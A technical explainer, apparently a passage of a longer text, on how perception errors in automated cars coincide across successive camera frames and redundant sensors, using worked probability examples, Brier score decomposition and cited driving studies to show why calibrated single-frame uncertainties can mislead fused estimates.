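# Dependent errors across frames and sensors, and the uncertainty of fused perception outputs

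## Error events, uncertainty estimates and fusion

A perception model turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as that a sign is a speed limit, a shape is a pedestrian, or the car ahead is 40 metres away. Because some of these statements are wrong, engineers of automated cars combine several of them, from successive camera images or different sensors, and assign the result a number that indicates how far the car may rely on it. The right number depends heavily on whether the errors tend to occur together.

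A car's camera records ten images of a traffic sign as the car approaches, and a neural network reads each one. The network misreads any single image with probability 0.08. If all ten readings give the same speed limit, the confidence they justify depends on how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, all ten readings would be wrong in about one in a hundred billion approaches. If mud on the lens spoils all ten images alike, the nine later readings add no information, and the probability of error stays at 0.08. Intermediate cases are also possible, and the ten readings alone are not enough to tell which case holds.

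The 0.08 is rounded from an experiment by Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), reported in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They started with 1,307 filmed approaches from a public German traffic-sign dataset, each 29 or 30 images long. The dataset has no record of the weather, so they added nine defects artificially, including rain, haze, darkness, dirt on the lens and motion blur. They generated combinations of these defects from historical German weather data and street locations. Each approach got one such setting, and only motion blur and artificial backlight could change between its images. From each approach in the test set they cut a stretch of ten images. Their network, which they had trained on images without regard to the order of filming, misread 7.89% of the images in these stretches. Because the defects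 were simulated, that rate describes this test and not any particular car on the road. The experiment is still relevant here because whatever spoils one image usually spoils its neighbours.

### Errors and what a system states about them

A frame is one measurement cycle of a sensor, such as one camera image, and a series is a run of successive frames showing the same object. An error event is a wrong output of a model on one input. It is coded 1, and a right output is coded 0. The analyst chooses what counts as wrong. For the sign, it is the wrong class. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) code a whole measurement cycle as 1 if it contains at least one safety-relevant error. Such an error may be a missed object, a phantom object, a badly wrong position or speed, or a cyclist classified as a pedestrian.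 They leave it to the analyst to decide which errors are safety-relevant, since that depends on what the car does with the information.

An uncertainty estimate is the stated probability that an output is wrong or, if the output is a quantity such as a distance, the stated variance. The estimate may be the same for every frame ("this network errs 8% of the time") or vary with the situation, such as being higher in fog than in sunshine.

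Sensors are redundant if each can supply the same information about the same scene. Berk and colleagues point out that a camera that classifies objects and a radar that locates them are complementary rather than redundant, because neither can replace the other. Successive frames from one camera are redundant in a looser sense, since each frame could supply the sign's class by itself.

Information fusion combines several outputs into one. The simplest rule for classes is voting. Groß and colleagues used the class that the network had chosen most often so far, with the most recent reading deciding ties. Uncertainty fusion is a separate step that combines the uncertainty estimates of the single outputs into one for the fused output. *UNCAP* (2025), a planning method for cooperating automated vehicles, does this when two cars detect the same object and each has its own calibrated confidence in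 the detection. Uncertainty fusion aims to estimate the joint uncertainty, which is the probability that the fused output is wrong or, for quantities, the covariance of the fused estimate. A system can do the first step well and the second badly, for example when voting picks the right sign more often than any single frame does but the fused uncertainty estimate is far too low.

### All wrong, or outvoted

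The joint uncertainty depends on the fusion rule, and two probabilities are easy to confuse here. The all-wrong probability is the probability that every one of the combined outputs is wrong. It is the relevant number when one correct output is enough. If a car brakes as soon as any of its three detectors reports a pedestrian, it misses the pedestrian only when all three do. (The price is more false alarms, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, note.)

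The car has to settle on one class for a traffic sign, so a single correct reading among ten does not help if the other nine agree on another class. For a majority vote, the usual simplification is to treat the fused output as wrong when more than half of the individual outputs are wrong. For three frames with independent errors at 0.08 each, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.08³, about 0.0005. The probability that at least two are wrong is 3 · 0.08² · 0.92 + 0.08³, about 0.018, which is some 35 times higher. With ten frames, the ratio is nearly four million. Quoting the all-wrong probability for a system that votes therefore makes it look far safer than it is, even when the errors are independent.

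The simplification is conservative when there are many classes, because four correct readings can outvote six wrong ones that are spread over six different signs.

### Independence and error correlation

Two error events are independent if one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that both occur is then the product of their individual probabilities. If errors in the traffic-sign experiment were independent across frames and occurred at a rate of 0.08, five or more of ten frames would be misread in only about 0.06% of series, and with fewer than five misreadings the vote cannot be wrong. Groß and colleagues found the vote wrong in 3.69% of cases at the tenth frame, at least sixty times as often. The vote still improved on single frames, which were wrong 7.89% of the time on average, but by far less than it would have if the errors had been independent.

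Conditional independence is a weaker property: independence once a stated condition, such as the weather, is known. Some invented figures show how it differs. Let 80% of approaches take place in clear weather, where the network misreads a frame with probability 0.02, and 20% in fog, where it does so with probability 0.32. The average is again 0.08. Let errors within either kind of weather be independent. Then two frames from the same approach are both wrong with probability

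0.8 · 0.02² + 0.2 · 0.32² = 0.0208,

more than three times the 0.0064 that comes from squaring 0.08. Nothing passes from the first frame to the second. A wrong first reading is simply evidence of fog, and fog makes the second error more likely.

Whether errors become independent under a given condition has to be tested on data. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and small photographs, then sorted the test images into eight bins by how uncertain the two networks' predictions were and measured the error correlation within each bin. The correlation stayed close to 1 in the bins with the most confident predictions. It fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 for the most uncertain predictions, depending on the dataset and how differently the two networks were built, but a statistical test still rejected independence.

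The correlation in question is the Pearson correlation of two error events, written ρ. Call the events X₁ and X₂, each equal to 1 with probability p. Each has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Their product is 1 only if both outputs are wrong, so its mean is P(both wrong). By the definition of the correlation,

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

and solving for the joint probability gives

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

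The first term is the probability that both outputs are wrong if their errors are independent, and the second is the amount added by dependence. At p = 0.08, a correlation of 0.1 raises the probability from 0.0064 to 0.0138, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.043. At ρ = 1 it reaches 0.08, and the second output provides no check on the first. (If the two error probabilities differ, p₁p₂ replaces p², and the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂) replaces p(1 − p).) Negative correlation could push the probability below p², but only slightly, because a probability cannot be negative. At p = 0.08, this means the correlation cannot fall below −0.087.

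Correlation coefficients are hard to picture. Berk and colleagues offer a more useful reading. Divide the formula by p, the probability that the first output is wrong, and the left side becomes a conditional probability:

P(second wrong | first wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p).

If two outputs each have error probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that the second is wrong given that the first is wrong is ρ + p(1 − ρ). The second term is at most p when ρ is positive, so this conditional probability is close to ρ when errors are rare. For example, if two sensors each err once in ten thousand cycles and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second is wrong in about three in ten of the cycles in which the first is wrong. The approximation is less accurate in the fog example, where p is 0.08, ρ is 0.196 and the conditional probability is 0.26.

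The error probability p and the correlation ρ determine how likely each combination of errors is for two outputs, but not for ten, because many different joint distributions of errors have the same pairwise correlations. Even for three networks, Gottschalk and colleagues need a further correlation, between the event that the first two are both wrong and the event that the third is wrong.

### How to judge an uncertainty estimate

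Checking a stated probability of 0.08 requires a long record, because a single reading cannot show whether it was right or wrong. An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if, among all outputs with stated uncertainty u, a fraction u is wrong. It is overconfident where the stated uncertainty is lower than the observed error rate.

The stated uncertainty needs to match the error rate at every stated value, not just on average. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) calls the first requirement auto-calibration and the second marginal calibration. Auto-calibration implies marginal calibration. For error events, marginal calibration only requires that the average stated uncertainty equal the overall error rate. In the fog example, an estimator that stated 0.10 in clear weather and zero in fog would be marginally calibrated because its average is 0.08, even though the network fails most often in fog.

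The usual summary measure is the Brier score, which comes from Brier's work on weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, here between u and the error event's value of 0 or 1, and lower is better. The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters worsen their expected score if they state any probability other than the one they believe (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

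The score splits into parts, and the parts are more informative than the total. Take all outputs with the same stated uncertainty u, of which a fraction q is wrong. Their mean squared difference is q(1 − u)² + (1 − q)u², which rearranges to (u − q)² + q(1 − q). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) carries this through for all groups together, and the result is

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

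Groß and colleagues call the three parts of the Brier score variance, resolution and unreliability. Much of the forecasting literature calls variance "uncertainty" and unreliability "reliability", which is confusing because a high "reliability" is then bad. Variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall error rate, and no estimator can change it. Resolution measures how far the error rates of the groups spread around p, so it is higher when an estimator separates easy cases from hard ones. Unreliability measures miscalibration as the average of (u − q)², where u is the stated uncertainty and q is the observed error rate. Groß and colleagues define overconfidence as the share of unreliability that comes from cases where u is below q.

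With the weather figures from above, three estimators compare as follows.

| Stated in clear weather / in fog | Variance | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.0736 | 0 | 0 | 0.0736 |
| 0.02 / 0.32 | 0.0736 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0592 |
| 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.0736 | 0.0144 | 0.0081 | 0.0673 |

The estimator in the last row is overconfident in both kinds of weather, and in fog it understates the risk by more than half. It still gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated estimator in the first row, because it distinguishes fog from sunshine. This is why Groß and colleagues warn against judging uncertainty estimates by the Brier score alone. For safety, overconfidence should be reported in a separate column.

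The resolution of 0.0144 also equals the amount by which the probability of two errors in the same approach exceeded p² (0.0208 − 0.0064). *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) expresses resolution as the variance of the outcome's expected value given the forecast. Here that is the variance of the error rate between clear weather and fog, and this variation also makes the errors in the two frames correlated.

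### Calibrated one by one, wrong together

The uncertainty estimates in the traffic-sign experiment were very good on single frames. Their unreliability was 0.0009, of which overconfidence accounted for 0.000007. A number computed from ten such estimates may still be unreliable, because calibration of single outputs doesn't measure how their errors coincide.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show this with a coin. One forecaster believes that each toss independently lands tails with probability 1/3. Another believes that the coin always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, but for ten tails in a row the first gives (1/3)^10, about 0.00002, and the second gives 1/3. Checking their forecasts for single tosses, however many, cannot show which forecaster is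 right.

Two hypothetical cameras each misread signs in 8% of frames. The first camera's errors are random and independent between frames. The second misreads 8% of signs in every frame and reads the rest correctly in every frame. A stated uncertainty of 0.08 per frame is perfectly calibrated for both and gives the same Brier score, but the probability of misreading a sign in ten frames in a row is about 10⁻¹¹ for the first camera and 0.08 for the second. Any formula that takes only the ten stated uncertainties as input must return the same answer for both cameras, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

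Scoring one input at a time can also hide differences between trained networks. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods of estimating uncertainty on artificial classification problems with known true probabilities. On single inputs, the methods had accuracies between 79.0% and 79.6% and almost the same calibration error. When the methods were scored on the probabilities they gave to the labels of ten inputs jointly, the best method's loss was about 30% below that of a plain network, while ensembles and dropout, two of the most popular methods, barely improved on it. The dependence in these problems comes from incomplete knowledge of the rule behind the labels, not from fog or a dirty lens, but the arithmetic is the same. To check a joint uncertainty, a tester has to score whole series, comparing one stated probability per approach with whether the fused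 reading was wrong.

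## Why errors repeat from frame to frame

Successive frames show the same object through the same lens, in much the same light. Safety engineers use the term "common cause" for a condition or fault that raises the error probability of several frames at once. The number of frames it can affect depends on how long it lasts.

### Causes, from seconds to months

Some causes of error are properties of the object and last as long as the car has it in view, usually a few seconds. Berk and colleagues give the example of an object with low reflectivity, which returns a weak signal in every measurement cycle. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for arguing that a perception component is safe, considers a car about to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the sensor misplaces an oncoming car several times in a row, the estimate of its speed may be wrong and the turning car may pull out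 too early. The method treats position errors caused by rain as independent once the rain is known, but not those caused by the oncoming car's surface, because the surface is the same in every frame.

Occlusion also tends to last seconds, and it often builds up over several frames. *GateTrace* (2026) examines cases where tracking software missed people crossing into a marked region of a crowded scene. One tracker missed 65 or 66 crossings by people who were hard to see. For 20 of these, the study could not link any output to the person within a second of the crossing, though some of the 20 may be badly placed boxes or mix-ups between people. In *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026), a licence-plate detector returned nothing in 8.3% of 3,263 frames even though a plate was present. The paper attributes most of these misses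 to occlusion because something hid the plate in about 8% of frames. This is weak evidence, since the two totals would match just as well if the detector had missed the plate in other frames.

A low sun that blinds a camera and a strong gust of rain are also matters of seconds, because the car soon turns or drives out of them. Weather in general lasts minutes to hours, and dirt stays on a lens until someone cleans it. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, show an insect on a rear camera that the car's surround-view software turned into a giant fly blocking the surroundings. Hardware faults can have almost any duration. A flipped bit may spoil one frame, a damaged processor causes errors until someone replaces it, and an unstable LiDAR connection may fail only at certain temperatures. (LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses.)

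Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues compared several of these causes in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). They simulated a car approaching a stop sign under 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction, and ran five object detectors on the images. Dense fog and darkness degraded detection most, and objects in front of the sign delayed recognition. Perception also degraded in a smaller number of drives with a real car.

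Errors caused by gaps in the training data last longest. A network that has never learned a particular variant of a sign is likely to misread it in frame after frame, on every approach and in every car that runs the same software. The errors continue, even in better weather, until someone retrains the network. Groß and colleagues distinguish such limits of the model from poor input quality and from use outside the intended setting, such as driving abroad with a network built for German roads.

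### How a hidden condition makes errors repeat

As in the earlier fog example, one error need not bring about the next. Let C be the condition during an approach, such as the weather, the state of the lens or the kind of sign, and let p(C) be the probability of misreading a frame under that condition. Assume that C stays the same for two frames and that their error events X₁ and X₂ are independent given C. Under a given condition, both frames are then wrong with probability p(C)². Averaging over conditions, written E, gives P(both wrong) = E[p(C)²], while the error probability of a single frame is p = E[p(C)]. The covariance of two error events is P(both wrong) − p², so

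Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[p(C)²] − (E[p(C)])² = Var(p(C)).

The covariance of the errors is the variance of the error probability across conditions. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the error correlation ρ. A variance cannot be negative, so a shared condition of this kind never makes errors coincide less often than they would if they were independent. If the network misread 8% of frames under every condition, the variance would be zero and the errors would be uncorrelated.

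Suppose that 90% of approaches are clear, with an error probability of 0.02, and 10% are degraded, with an error probability of 0.62. The numbers are invented, but the average is the familiar one:

p = 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.62 = 0.08

Var(p(C)) = 0.9 · 0.02² + 0.1 · 0.62² − 0.08² = 0.0324

ρ = 0.0324 / (0.08 · 0.92) ≈ 0.44

The probability that both frames are wrong is 0.0064 + 0.0324 = 0.0388. Dividing by 0.08 gives the probability that an error repeats in the next frame, about 0.49. In the fog example, which had the same average error, ρ was 0.196. Concentrating the errors in half as many approaches more than doubles ρ.

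Bayes' rule explains the jump from 0.08 to 0.49. Before any reading, the probability of a degraded approach is 0.1. After one wrong reading it is 0.062/0.08, or about 0.78, because most wrong readings come from degraded approaches. The next frame is therefore wrong with probability 0.78 · 0.62 + 0.22 · 0.02, or about 0.49. After two wrong readings the approach is almost certainly degraded, and the probability of a third error is 0.61. Further errors cannot raise this probability above 0.62.

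The hidden condition includes only what the analyst has not already held fixed. Berk and colleagues use "dependence" for effects that last seconds, and they treat weather separately, as an error rate that changes over hours. The formula covers both kinds of effect. If an engineer computes ρ from rainy drives alone, the difference between rain and sunshine no longer contributes to it, but differences between oncoming cars still do. To get an overall error probability, *The missing link* weights each condition by how often it occurs and suggests weather offices and vehicle sales statistics as sources for those frequencies.

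### Trackers and other systems with memory

The derivation assumes that the frames share nothing except the condition, which is false if the system reuses its earlier outputs. A tracker is software that links detections of the same object across frames and predicts where the object will be next. If it accepts a phantom, it can keep reporting it after the detector has stopped. Many trackers that follow an object through a video by its appearance search near its last estimated position, so once the estimate has drifted off the object, the next search starts in the wrong place. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the example of a sheep whose rapid movements cause this drift, and it counts a failure only when the estimate's overlap with the true position stays low over consecutive frames.

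Even a majority vote has this kind of memory. Suppose that a network misreads a sign six times in the same way and then reads it correctly. Under the voting rule of Groß and colleagues, the fused output stays wrong for five more frames, although every one of those five readings is right. For outputs with memory, the covariance gains a second term:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Var(p(C)) + E[Cov(X₁, X₂ | C)].

This version assumes that both frames have the same error probability under a given condition. The added term is the average covariance that remains when the condition is known, so recording the weather accurately doesn't remove it.

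A tracker can bridge a short series of misses, but it can also prolong a phantom. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compared two LiDAR systems on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. One system used a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that predicts each object's motion and corrects the prediction with new measurements. It produced fewer phantom cars than the other system (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and would have required about 50% more unnecessary braking in total. The comparison doesn't isolate the tracker's effect, because the two systems also used different detectors. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, the order was reversed.

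### Measuring repetition

The most direct measurement is the correlation between errors at each time lag. For a lag of k frames, an engineer takes all pairs of frames that far apart in the same series, finds the share in which both are wrong, subtracts p² and divides by p(1 − p). The result is the same at every lag (0.44 in the example) if the condition never changes within a series, but falls as the lag grows if the condition does change.

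Suppose degraded stretches last 20 frames on average and clear stretches 180, and a stretch's chance of ending is the same in each of its frames. One frame in ten is still degraded. The correlation at lag k is then 0.44 · 0.944ᵏ, where 0.944 is 1 − 1/20 − 1/180. It is 0.42 for neighbouring frames, 0.25 at ten frames and 0.03 at fifty. A measured curve that levels off above zero points to causes that outlast the series, such as weather or a gap in the training data.

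The lengths of error runs are easier to picture than a correlation. Berk and colleagues define λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ as the rates at which at least one, at least two and at least three errors in a row occur. With F₀ for an error-free cycle, F₁ for the first error of a run, F₂ for the second and so on, and with t for the duration of a cycle,

λ₁ = P(F₀) · P(F₁ | F₀) / t

λ₂ = λ₁ · P(F₂ | F₁, F₀)

λ₃ = λ₂ · P(F₃ | F₂, F₁, F₀).

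The conditional probabilities contain all the dependence. The expected numbers per 1,000 frames for the 90/10 example are given below, assuming long series under a constant condition.

| Per 1,000 frames | Independent errors | Hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames | 80 | 80 |
| Runs of at least one error | 74 | 41 |
| Runs of at least two errors | 5.9 | 15 |
| Runs of at least three errors | 0.5 | 9 |

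At ten frames a second, dividing the run counts by 100 gives Berk's rates per second. The hidden condition nearly halves the number of runs and makes runs of three or more about 19 times as frequent, without changing the number of wrong frames. A second error follows the first with probability 0.36 here, less than the 0.49 above, because the correct frame before a run is some evidence of a clear approach. The longer runs are also harder to measure because, as Berk and colleagues note, λ₂ can never exceed λ₁, so a test drive always yields less data on λ₂ than on λ₁.

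All these figures depend on the frame rate. An error that lasts two seconds fills four frames at two frames a second and twenty at ten, so durations in seconds are easier to compare between datasets. Counting each wrong frame as a separate error also overstates the number of errors. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), one misleading situation sets off several consecutive false alarms, partly because the three-second prediction windows overlap. The study therefore groups these alarms into events and reports false-alarm events per minute.

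### Why long runs matter most

Collision protection and adaptive cruise control react only to information that stays consistent over several cycles, as Berk and colleagues point out, so a phantom that lasts one cycle normally has no effect. For these functions the relevant rate is λ₂, λ₃ or the rate for an even longer run of errors, and the error rate per frame is a poor guide to it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) examines the consequences of phantoms in traffic recorded on German motorways. A false alarm there has noticeable consequences only if it lasts more than a second and causes persistent emergency braking. One second of such braking leads to a severe collision only if the car behind is following at less than 20 metres at 130 km/h.

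A similar threshold applies to missed objects. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses in a row would practically never happen if misses were independent with a probability of 0.08 per frame, but under the 90/10 example the probability is about one in 8,000.

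A perception error can also cause harm after it has ended. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from the perception output. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Waiting for repeated detections protects against short phantoms, but it can delay the response to a real object that drops out and reappears. Vassilev and colleagues therefore require more than one confident detection of the stop sign. The detectors' average confidence must reach 0.75 before the car comes within stopping distance and then stay there, since a sudden drop could make the car stop braking.

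### Persistence in recorded driving

Some measured errors last far longer than any of these thresholds. In the nuScenes data, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom that stayed roughly 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, or 39 frames, and a real vehicle ahead in the same lane that another system missed for 38 frames. On Argoverse 2, the second system failed to match a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds. The car and the vehicle both slowed and stopped during that time, and a stationary sensor records nearly the same scene in each frame.

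The paper selected these cases to illustrate its metrics, so they show how long errors can last, but not how long they usually last. Three phantoms from a single scene lasted 24, 3 and 3 frames. The matching rule also contributes to the long misses, because it counts an object as missed if the nearest available detection is more than two metres away. A vehicle that the system detects in slightly the wrong place can therefore be counted as undetected.

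*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) provides broader but less direct evidence. Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor to predict from a LiDAR detector's internal activity whether the detector was missing a road user in the corridor ahead, which happened in 15.25% of 6,019 test frames. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor assigned the higher alarm score to the frame with the miss about 69% of the time. When they trained it to predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead, the figure was still about 69%, and at 2.5 seconds it was 67%. Misses that persist would produce this pattern, and Yatbaz and colleagues name them as a possible contributor. A hidden condition that persists would also produce it, even if no single miss lasted, as on a busy street where the detector misses one pedestrian now and a different one later.

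*Following the Flow* (2026) studies event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. For each object, it reports the longest unbroken run of misses as a share of the time the object was present. The existing detectors in its comparison responded in bursts with frequent gaps, so neither their detections nor their misses lasted the whole time an object was present.

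### Errors that come and go

Older work on ordinary video shows how unstable outputs can be when nothing visible has changed. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames before and ten after it, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Human reviewers removed neighbouring frames with noticeable motion, blur or a change of background, leaving a median of 20 similar frames per video.

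On the first of Shankar and colleagues' two datasets, a standard classifier was right on 67.5% of the chosen frames. The figure dropped to 52.5% when they counted a video as right only if the classifier was right on every similar frame. For 20 similar frames, independent errors would have reduced the figure to about 0.04% (0.675²⁰), while perfectly coinciding errors would have left it at 67.5%. The result is much closer to perfect coincidence, but the classifier still got at least one near-identical frame wrong in more than a fifth of the videos where it got the chosen frame right.

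The test detects flicker but doesn't measure how many frames in a row are wrong, because it counts a video with one wrong frame the same as a video with twenty. The reviewers also selected similar frames, which removed many of the changes that end a run of errors on the road, such as a passing truck or a turn out of the sun.

Further training on video frames made the classifier more accurate without making it steadier. Its accuracy on the chosen frames rose to 80.8%, but the drop to the stricter figure barely changed, from 15.0 to 15.1 points. These classifiers are old, though brief errors also occur in current detectors. Kaul and colleagues found large numbers of short-lived phantoms in the Argoverse 2 data, which has ten annotated frames a second. NuScenes has two, so an error lasting less than half a second may fall between annotated frames.

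## Why redundant sensors and models fail together

A second sensor can help where a second frame does not, since mud on a camera lens affects every frame but leaves the radar clear. How much it helps depends on what the two sensors share. A channel is a sensor together with the software that turns its data into an output. Two channels on one car always share the scene in front of it, and they may also share a dirty windscreen, a clock, a set of training labels or a programming mistake.

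### What channels share on the way from scene to output

Redundant sensors can fail together when conditions in the scene affect all of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, LiDAR and radar faults by cause. It lists fog as affecting cameras and LiDAR, and rain, snow and airborne dust as affecting all three. Rain scatters light, and water on a radar's cover weakens its radio signal. Other causes affect only one kind of sensor. A low sun can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which electromagnetic interference from a power transformer makes a radar send wrong data.

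Dirt, insects and condensation can impair every type of sensor. Two cameras behind one windscreen look through the same dirt. A radar has its own cover, but slush from the road can coat both the cover and the windscreen.

To combine two channels, the software needs each sensor's position and the time of each measurement. If the data from both channels arrive 0.8 seconds late and the software treats them as current, both channels will place an oncoming car with a closing speed of 50 km/h about 11 metres from its actual position. Comparing the channels would reveal the fault if only one were late, but here they agree.

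Weather, dirt and timing faults corrupt the data before a neural network processes it. A network can also misinterpret good data because of what it has learned, and using different hardware protects less against that. The networks behind two cameras often learn from the same images. A radar network cannot learn from images, but it may learn from the same recorded drives and labels as a camera network. If those drives contain no overturned lorry, neither network learns to recognise one. If the annotators routinely left out a certain kind of object, both learn to ignore it.

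The last stage is fusion. Gottschalk and colleagues distinguish between systems that run a separate network for each sensor and then combine the results, and systems that feed the data from all sensors into a single network. A single network produces only one output, with no second to check it against. Separate networks still depend on the same fusion software, so a bug that discards stationary objects discards them no matter which sensor detected them.

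| Stage | Two cameras can share | A camera and a radar can share |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and weather | Darkness, glare, fog, rain, snow, dust | Rain, snow, dust |
| Mounting and window | Dirt and condensation, often on one windscreen | Dirt and condensation, on separate covers |
| Clock and calibration | Late data, errors in the car's reference position | Late data, errors in the car's reference position |
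| Training data and labels | Images, labels and the gaps in both | Recorded drives, labels and the gaps in both |
| Network design | Often the whole network | Little, if each has its own network |
| Fusion software | All of it | All of it |

### Faults that cross sensor types

Fusion software often treats faults in different sensor types as independent. Possenti and colleagues find this reasonable for an isolated condition such as a low sun, but expect it to be wrong for faults in the sensors' built-in software, calibration faults and combinations of causes. Software faults freeze or delay the data before fusion begins. Calibration faults shift positions while every sensor still appears to work normally, and giving one sensor less weight does not correct the shift.

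Possenti and colleagues call faults with combined causes "synergistic". For example, vibration knocks a camera and a LiDAR out of alignment, and fog then reduces the data that could have revealed the misalignment. If the clocks of a camera and a radar drift apart, the same car may be detected twice, and radar echoes from nearby walls add more copies. Such faults can resemble ordinary clutter, so a monitor that checks for single faults may miss them.

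Part of this argument concerns faults that fusion software fails to notice, rather than errors that coincide. A frozen image in one camera is not a common cause, but it becomes one if all the cameras run the same firmware and the same event triggers the bug in each. The list of faults is also less reassuring about weather than the argument is. Low sun favours the argument, but the list includes rain, snow, dust and condensation as causes that affect every sensor type.

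The taxonomy shows which faults sensors could share but not how often sensors share them. Possenti and colleagues derived the synergistic faults by combining single ones, and they report no error correlations. They also provide software with 94 routines that add simulated faults to recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data. The software handles each sensor type separately and puts at most one fault into a frame, so an engineer who wants to study a snowstorm would have to schedule matching faults for every sensor. The resulting correlation would depend on how severe the engineer made the faults, and nobody has yet calibrated the severity settings against damaged sensors.

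Combined causes can also involve two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the conditions, such as a LiDAR in fog. A cracked lens that lets in moisture falls under both, so two teams that each work to one standard could both overlook it.

### One hidden condition, two channels

The result for two frames under a hidden condition carries over to two channels. Let p₁(C) and p₂(C) be the two channels' error probabilities under condition C. If their errors are independent once C is known, the same averaging over conditions gives

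P(both wrong) = E[p₁(C) · p₂(C)]

Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[p₁(C) · p₂(C)] − E[p₁(C)] · E[p₂(C)] = Cov(p₁(C), p₂(C)).

The covariance of the two channels' errors equals the covariance of their error probabilities across conditions. If the channels have the same error probability as each other under every condition, this covariance reduces to the variance that applies to frames. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when one channel tends to err more under the conditions where the other errs less. It is zero if either channel's error probability is constant across conditions.

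In an invented example, 80% of approaches are clear, 10% are foggy and 10% are full of steel structures, such as guard rails and bridges, that return confusing radar echoes. The camera errs with probability 0.62 in fog and 0.02 otherwise, the LiDAR with probability 0.44 in fog and 0.04 otherwise, and the radar with probability 0.62 among steel and 0.02 otherwise. Each sensor therefore has an average error probability of 0.08.

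| Channel paired with the camera | Both wrong | Covariance | ρ | Second wrong if the camera is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second, identical camera | 0.0388 | 0.0324 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| LiDAR | 0.0280 | 0.0216 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Any channel with independent errors | 0.0064 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Radar | 0.0028 | −0.0036 | −0.05 | 0.035 |

All the sensors have the same overall error rate, but the camera and LiDAR are wrong at the same time ten times as often as the camera and radar are. When the camera is wrong, there is probably fog, and this radar works well in fog. An engineer choosing a sensor to pair with the camera therefore needs error rates for each condition.

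*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) claims that some pairs of sensors, such as camera and radar, have completely uncorrelated errors. Bad weather impairs the camera but not the radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause errors in the radar but not the camera. The claim holds if bad weather and metal objects occur independently and nothing else affects either sensor.

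The condition that nothing else affects either sensor is hard to meet. Suppose that in 1% of approaches a timing fault makes the camera and the radar each err independently with probability 0.9, and that the figures above apply to the other 99%. The average error probability rises only from 0.080 to 0.088. The probability that both are wrong almost quadruples, from 0.0028 to 0.0109, and the correlation turns positive, so one rare shared fault can outweigh the benefit of combining sensors with different weaknesses.

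The 2017 paper acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and LiDAR, but it argues that they err in different ways, because the camera misses objects while the LiDAR reports phantoms caused by particles in the air. A LiDAR phantom elsewhere does not count as an error if we are only counting missed pedestrians. But the LiDAR also misses more objects in fog, which shortens its range and thins out its measurements, as Possenti and colleagues describe. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the driving dataset of that name, similarly argues for combining cameras, LiDAR and radar because they have different failure modes in difficult conditions, but sensors with different failure modes can still fail at the same time.

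As with frames, any shared difficulty that C leaves out adds another term to the covariance. For example, a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van is harder for both channels to detect in any weather.

### Programs written independently

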